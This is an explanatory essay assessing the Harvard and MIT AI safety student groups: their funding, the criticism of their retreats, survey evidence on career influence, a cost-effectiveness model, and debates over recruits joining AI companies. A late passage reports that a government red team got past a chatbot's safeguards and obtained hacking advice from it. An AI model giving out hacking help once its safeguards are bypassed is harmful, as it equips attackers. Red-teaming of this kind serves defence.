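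Open Philanthropy funded the groups under a programme to reduce global catastrophic risks, but a student might have joined for the intellectual puzzles without knowing the donor's reason for paying for dinner.

Ahmed has made a general charge of this kind, though her example is not from Boston. She told Hendrix that a philosopher had asked her whether AI safety had a culture of disclosure, like the rules for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed answered that it had "a hard opposite". She and her colleagues had seen people on the field's forums suggest leaving out or playing down links to effective altruism. Tiku found something similar at Stanford, where Mukobi's email advertising a student-led seminar warned of human extinction but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

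HAIST's founders said from the start that Harvard already had outreach based on effective altruism, and that they thought a group for AI safety alone could attract people with other motives. They focused their website and meetings on research and talked little about existential risk. They expected this to build skills and credibility that would help members find jobs, and thought it made for a healthier atmosphere than sitting around discussing frightening things.

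The group's organisers were open with members and the press about the risks of advanced AI. They wanted members to think about what it could do to humanity, and their introductory course began with several weeks on safety before the more technical material. Xander Davies, HAIST's director, told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that he had started the group after encountering arguments that powerful AI "might pose serious risks to humanity".

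It is therefore hard to argue that the groups concealed their purpose, but it is less clear that they were open about their funding. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that HAIST was not an effective altruism organisation but received money from the movement's philanthropies. A student who heard about the reading group from a friend may well not have known that. MAIA is much clearer today, since it states its concern about human extinction and names its funder on its website.

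The technical message may also help explain why the 2022 research programme attracted many students with little interest in safety. Talking more about the risks might have put some of them off and saved mentors' time.

### Retreats and social pressure

Banerjee's deeper complaint was about how students come to believe in the cause. Three months after discovering effective altruism, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met there said AI safety was the most important problem. He knew too little to argue and had no time to look up the counterarguments. He went home convinced and didn't begin to have doubts until months later. He found afterwards that people in the movement asked him to justify himself only when he disagreed.

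Banerjee was describing effective altruism groups, mostly Columbia's, and some of his criticism does not apply to HAIST or MAIA. He objected to a course that opened with charity and animal welfare and led students towards AI by the sixth week. A course advertised as AI safety does not make that shift. One commenter on his post suggested that AI safety should have a movement separate from effective altruism, and HAIST was already close to that.

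His point about retreats does apply. The Boston organisers called their two retreats in autumn 2022 unusually impactful because several participants at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field. Banerjee would take the same result as a warning. A weekend among enthusiastic researchers can give students good reasons to change their plans, or it can make disagreement uncomfortable, and a survey on the last day cannot show which happened. The organisers would learn more by asking the students again a year later, and by asking them for the best argument against their view.

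Banerjee conceded that he probably overestimated how much organisers influence people, since those who stay often held similar views already. If he is right, retreats are less manipulative than he feared, but they also change fewer careers than supporters think. The Carnegie Mellon student who kept a diary of the March 2026 retreat resisted the pressure and still planned to go to graduate school.

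### The charge of a manufactured movement

The criticism reached national politics in November 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest, and concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots.

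Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll is weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many ways besides what American donors fund.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, answered Roytburg more directly. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers the billionaires talk about. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), later research by the Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns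 about AI. This supports Adelstein's claim and suggests that if donors had paid to make the public fear extinction, they had little success.

The attacks have continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer article reported that by April 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and started a political fundraising group focused on AI. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the article. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that in September the administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom", while critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. A month later, in the student publication article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

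The Boston groups are a useful test of Weiss-Blatt's claim, though Roytburg's account of the 2025 dispute does not mention them. Students started HAIST on their own initiative in the spring of 2022, with some money from other backers, several months before Open Philanthropy's first published grant for it. The groups' scale, however, came largely from Open Philanthropy, which by 2023 supplied nearly all of CBAI's income and could probably have closed both groups' offices by declining to renew a grant. Weiss-Blatt's description therefore fits the groups' finances much better than their origins. Dependence on one donor also does not show that the students' concern was insincere, or that anyone told them what to think.

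## What the evidence says about the disputed points

### Do student groups change careers?

The multiplier argument holds only if student groups change people's career choices. Most of the published evidence that they do comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, and neither helps much in judging HAIST or MAIA.

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the first survey, and 217 answered. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, though Open Philanthropy offered each respondent $200, payable to them or to a charity they chose. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity nominated people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and nobody could volunteer. Some of those advisers worked at organisations that respondents then rated.

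Respondents gave 60–70% of the credit for their impact to organisations and only 10–20% to meetup groups and discussion platforms. Open Philanthropy calculated that university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit that went to groups, or 53% when it gave more weight to the respondents whose careers it thought most valuable.

This is the closest published result in either survey to one for Harvard alone, but it combines four universities, and Harvard's part covers four separate groups. Those were mostly effective altruism groups, and HAIST did not exist until 2022. MIT did much worse. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, thought groups there might have room to achieve far more. That could have been a reason to fund a new group at MIT, but it is not evidence of what MAIA has achieved since.

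Asya writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that in the second survey, in 2023, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group, without prompting, as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. This was the most common answer, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at 20%. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one project that Asya's team was funding.

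Asya does not break the 25% down by university. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so HAIST and MAIA had less than a year to influence respondents. Asya's team also found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of outreach, and respondents knew that a major funder of such work was asking. Asya acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

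A larger problem is that both surveys mainly asked people already in or close to the field what had brought them there. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". People who tried a group and lost interest were mostly not in the sample. The survey would have produced the same 82 answers whether the groups had reached 1,000 students, of whom about 8% went on to credit them, or 20,000, of whom 0.4% did. Some of the 82 might also have entered the field without a group.

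The Boston groups could run a better test for little money. Their introductory courses have had many more applicants than participants, so the organisers could ask everyone who applied, accepted or not, what they were doing three years later. The accepted students were presumably stronger already, but the organisers could solve that by admitting borderline applicants by lottery and comparing those who got in with those who didn't. Neither group appears to have published such a comparison.

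### Where former organisers and members work

MIT AI Alignment says its members and alumni have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others work in policy or government. The AI Safety Student Team displays employers' logos on its home page. Neither group says how many people each employer hired.

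Individual careers are easier to check. According to MATS's *Xander Davies* profile, HAIST's founder, Xander Davies, leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. He was also on the institute's founding team, according to *Xander Davies*, a page from OATML, the Oxford research group where he is a doctoral student. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes Gatlen Culp, a MAIA executive who was also a contractor for METR. The table lists seven others whose positions are public, though some positions may be out of date.

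| Person | Part in the Boston groups | Later position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Founded and led HAIST | UK AI Security Institute | MATS |
| Trevor Levin | Co-founded CBAI, helped run the 2022 retreats | Open Philanthropy | Its staff page |
| Sam Marks | Organised the 2022 intro fellowship | Anthropic | CAIAC |
| Gabe Wu | Directed HAIST | OpenAI, alignment staff | Asya |
| Adam Kaufman | Joined a HAIST reading group | Redwood Research | Asya |
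| Nikola Jurković | Deputy director of AISST | METR, intern (2024) | AI Safety Student Team |
| Benjamin Edelman | AISST member | US AI Safety Institute, incoming fellow (2024) | AI Safety Student Team |
| Eddie Zhang | AISST member | OpenAI, on leave from a Harvard PhD (2024) | AI Safety Student Team |
| Gatlen Culp | MAIA executive | METR, contractor (2025) | ERA Fellowship |

Three of the nine went to AI companies, three to nonprofits that study AI risk, two to government institutes and one to the groups' own funder. These nine are a poor guide to what the typical member goes on to do, because someone had a reason to publicise each of their careers.

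It is also hard to credit the groups with recruiting Davies or Levin, who helped build them, or Marks, who taught the course. Kaufman and Wu are better examples. Kaufman told Asya that without HAIST he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do, and that a conversation at a retreat probably led to his job. Wu said HAIST's members kept pushing him to apply for things. Both accounts are believable, but people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise.

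### Is a student group good value?

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a detailed estimate of what a group like HAIST or MAIA is worth. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* puts the benefit of a student group costing $350,000 at 50 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or about 140 per million dollars.

One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models hard to trick. Better researchers and more relevant topics count for more, and later work counts for less. For each participant, the Center calculated:

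QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt, from year 0 to year 60

"Scientist-equivalence" is the value of the participant's likely job compared with a research scientist's. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, so each contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, they would all work on topics irrelevant to safety, which count as zero. Together they produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

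With more realistic assumptions, the results were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| The Center's course for undergraduates (MLSS) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
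| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The Center gave a low score to its own course, which it had already discontinued, so it was not simply advertising its work. But the student group it modelled was a "hypothetical, representative amalgam" of real ones, similar to HAIST, MAIA and their Stanford counterpart. The inputs came from the Center's staff and from a survey of unnamed people who run such programmes. Some of those surveyed may have been from Boston, but the 50 QARYs are not a measurement of either Boston group. The Center wrote that it had filled in most assumptions "following a short moment of thought".

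Some of those assumptions change the result a great deal. The Center estimated the student group's benefit at 170 QARYs before adjusting for ability and the relevance of the research, and at 980 afterwards. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI, and time then reduced the estimate to 50. The Center thought two reasonable views about which research is relevant could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

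The Center applied a time discount of 20% for each year of delay, so research done eight years from now counts for 17% (0.8⁸) of its value today. At 30%, a rate the Center also found plausible, it would count for 6%. Higher rates reduce the estimated value of every student programme, but they affect student groups least because some members are PhD students who will soon be doing research. The student group ranks first of the four student programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

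The cost of the two Boston groups is partly known. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,170,000 for the two. If the grant covered one year and each group produced the Center's figure of 50 QARYs, they would have produced about 85 QARYs per million dollars, 40% below the published estimate of 140. To match that estimate, each group would have to produce about 82. That may be realistic, because the grant may have paid for bigger programmes than the Center assumed, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

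One reader also asked how a scientist could do 84 years' worth of research in one year. One of the model's developers explained that the imagined scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before discounts. A reader who looked through the code found ability values of one, not ten, and asked where the ten came from. With a scientist of average ability, direct funding would produce about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group would look eight times better than direct funding instead of slightly worse.

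Another reader wanted to know which inputs came from evidence, such as participants' feedback, and which were the Center's opinions. Without that distinction, the model is useful mainly for showing which assumptions people should argue about. The model is also out of date. The Center justified its discount rate by arguing that researchers matter most early on, when a field has three people rather than 300. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, two organisations estimate that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will complete training in 2026. By the Center's own reasoning, one more student researcher is now worth less than in 2023.

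No newer model of a student group seems to have replaced it. The closest is a rough calculation by 80,000 Hours about BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 students now have full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has in effect added nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is a guess at a number the surveys don't provide. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025. If both headcounts are roughly right, a large part of the field has taken a BlueDot course, and many of those people may well have joined anyway.

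### When recruits join AI companies

The Center's model counts a safety researcher at OpenAI as a benefit, but some people who worry about AI would see that as a harm because the researcher helps a company racing to build more powerful systems.

Commenters on Asya's essay argued about this in March 2026. One feared that outreach supplies people for capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress even though half the graduates went into capabilities work. This argument works if the ratio matters most, but it does not answer someone who thinks the danger depends on how fast capabilities advance, since 500 more people would be advancing them.

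The best data in that discussion on where people ended up working came from MATS, the mentoring programme that Kaufman attended. In one analysis of its alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities was therefore about 56:1. A commenter from MATS gave a much lower ratio, 8:1, from data that follow alumni over time, but also thought that one new safety researcher might offset 100 new capabilities researchers.

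Even the 8:1 ratio is probably too favourable for an introductory student course. MATS chooses from many applicants who already want to work on safety, while HAIST and MAIA teach beginners, and many students in their first research programme cared more about AI than about its risks. Neither group has published how many of its former members work on capabilities.

The ratios also depend on calling alignment work "safety", which some critics dispute. One commenter argued that making current models more reliable helps companies deploy them faster without solving the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. Research by the groups' own members can be read either way. According to the AI Safety Student Team, Harvard undergraduate Rowan Wang contributed to a method that detects when a model is about to produce something harmful and diverts it. This makes the model harder to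 misuse, but it could also make a company more comfortable releasing a stronger one.

Davies, by contrast, chose a government institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice from it. The team tells companies what it finds so that they can fix the problem. Supporters and critics of the companies can probably both welcome this work, although it also improves the companies' products.

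Some critics also blame the movement for the existence of the AI companies. A commenter wrote that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic loosely resulted from earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that those efforts were probably harmful overall if the companies are counted. Asya replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Asya thinks that without that movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. Asya added that AI now attracts so much money and interest that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up.

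That last point is the most relevant to Boston, where the spending began in 2022. A student group did not cause the race, and a handful of its alumni will not noticeably accelerate it. But the same reasoning makes it harder to claim that they will noticeably reduce the risk, unless so few good people work on safety that each one matters much more.

### Shorter forecasts

Student outreach takes a long time to produce results, which matters more as people expect powerful AI sooner. One commenter on Asya's essay expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028. The commenter guessed that perhaps half of those who start working seriously on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and suggested spending less on beginners. Another replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, not through research. The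 first commenter agreed that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications. If so, the objection applies more to HAIST and MAIA's technical courses than to the policy course at Harvard.

Asya, posting as abergal, accepted the concern for programmes aimed at high school students but not for most other programmes. Asya wrote that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. Max Nadeau, who discovered the AI safety community while at Harvard, had three weeks to learn the material before helping to teach a machine learning bootcamp. The job led to an internship at Redwood Research, and he now works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving.

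He was unusually quick. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that people often took two to four years to go from first hearing about effective altruism to being involved enough for its advisers to notice. Someone can do useful work before a funder's adviser hears of it, and students who start with AI safety directly may move faster. Still, two to four years is a long time if the 2028 forecast is about right. A student who started at Harvard in autumn 2026 will normally graduate in 2030, but a PhD student who joins the same reading group may already be able to do research.

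Some organisers think short AI timelines make recruiting more attractive. Yixiong Hao, who co-directs the AI safety group at Georgia Tech, told the university that there was little he could do directly over the next three to five years, and that he had "higher leverage in convincing smart people" to work on the problem. This makes sense if the people he convinces can contribute sooner than he can, but other undergraduates would face the same delay.

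A commenter on Asya's essay argued for recruiting now because staff at Anthropic and other new donors may soon give far more to AI safety, and the field will then need people who can use the money well. Training them takes time, so the commenter thought that starting after the donations arrive would be too late. Asya's list of projects worth starting in 2026 still included retreats where university students meet professionals, along with programmes for mid-career people.
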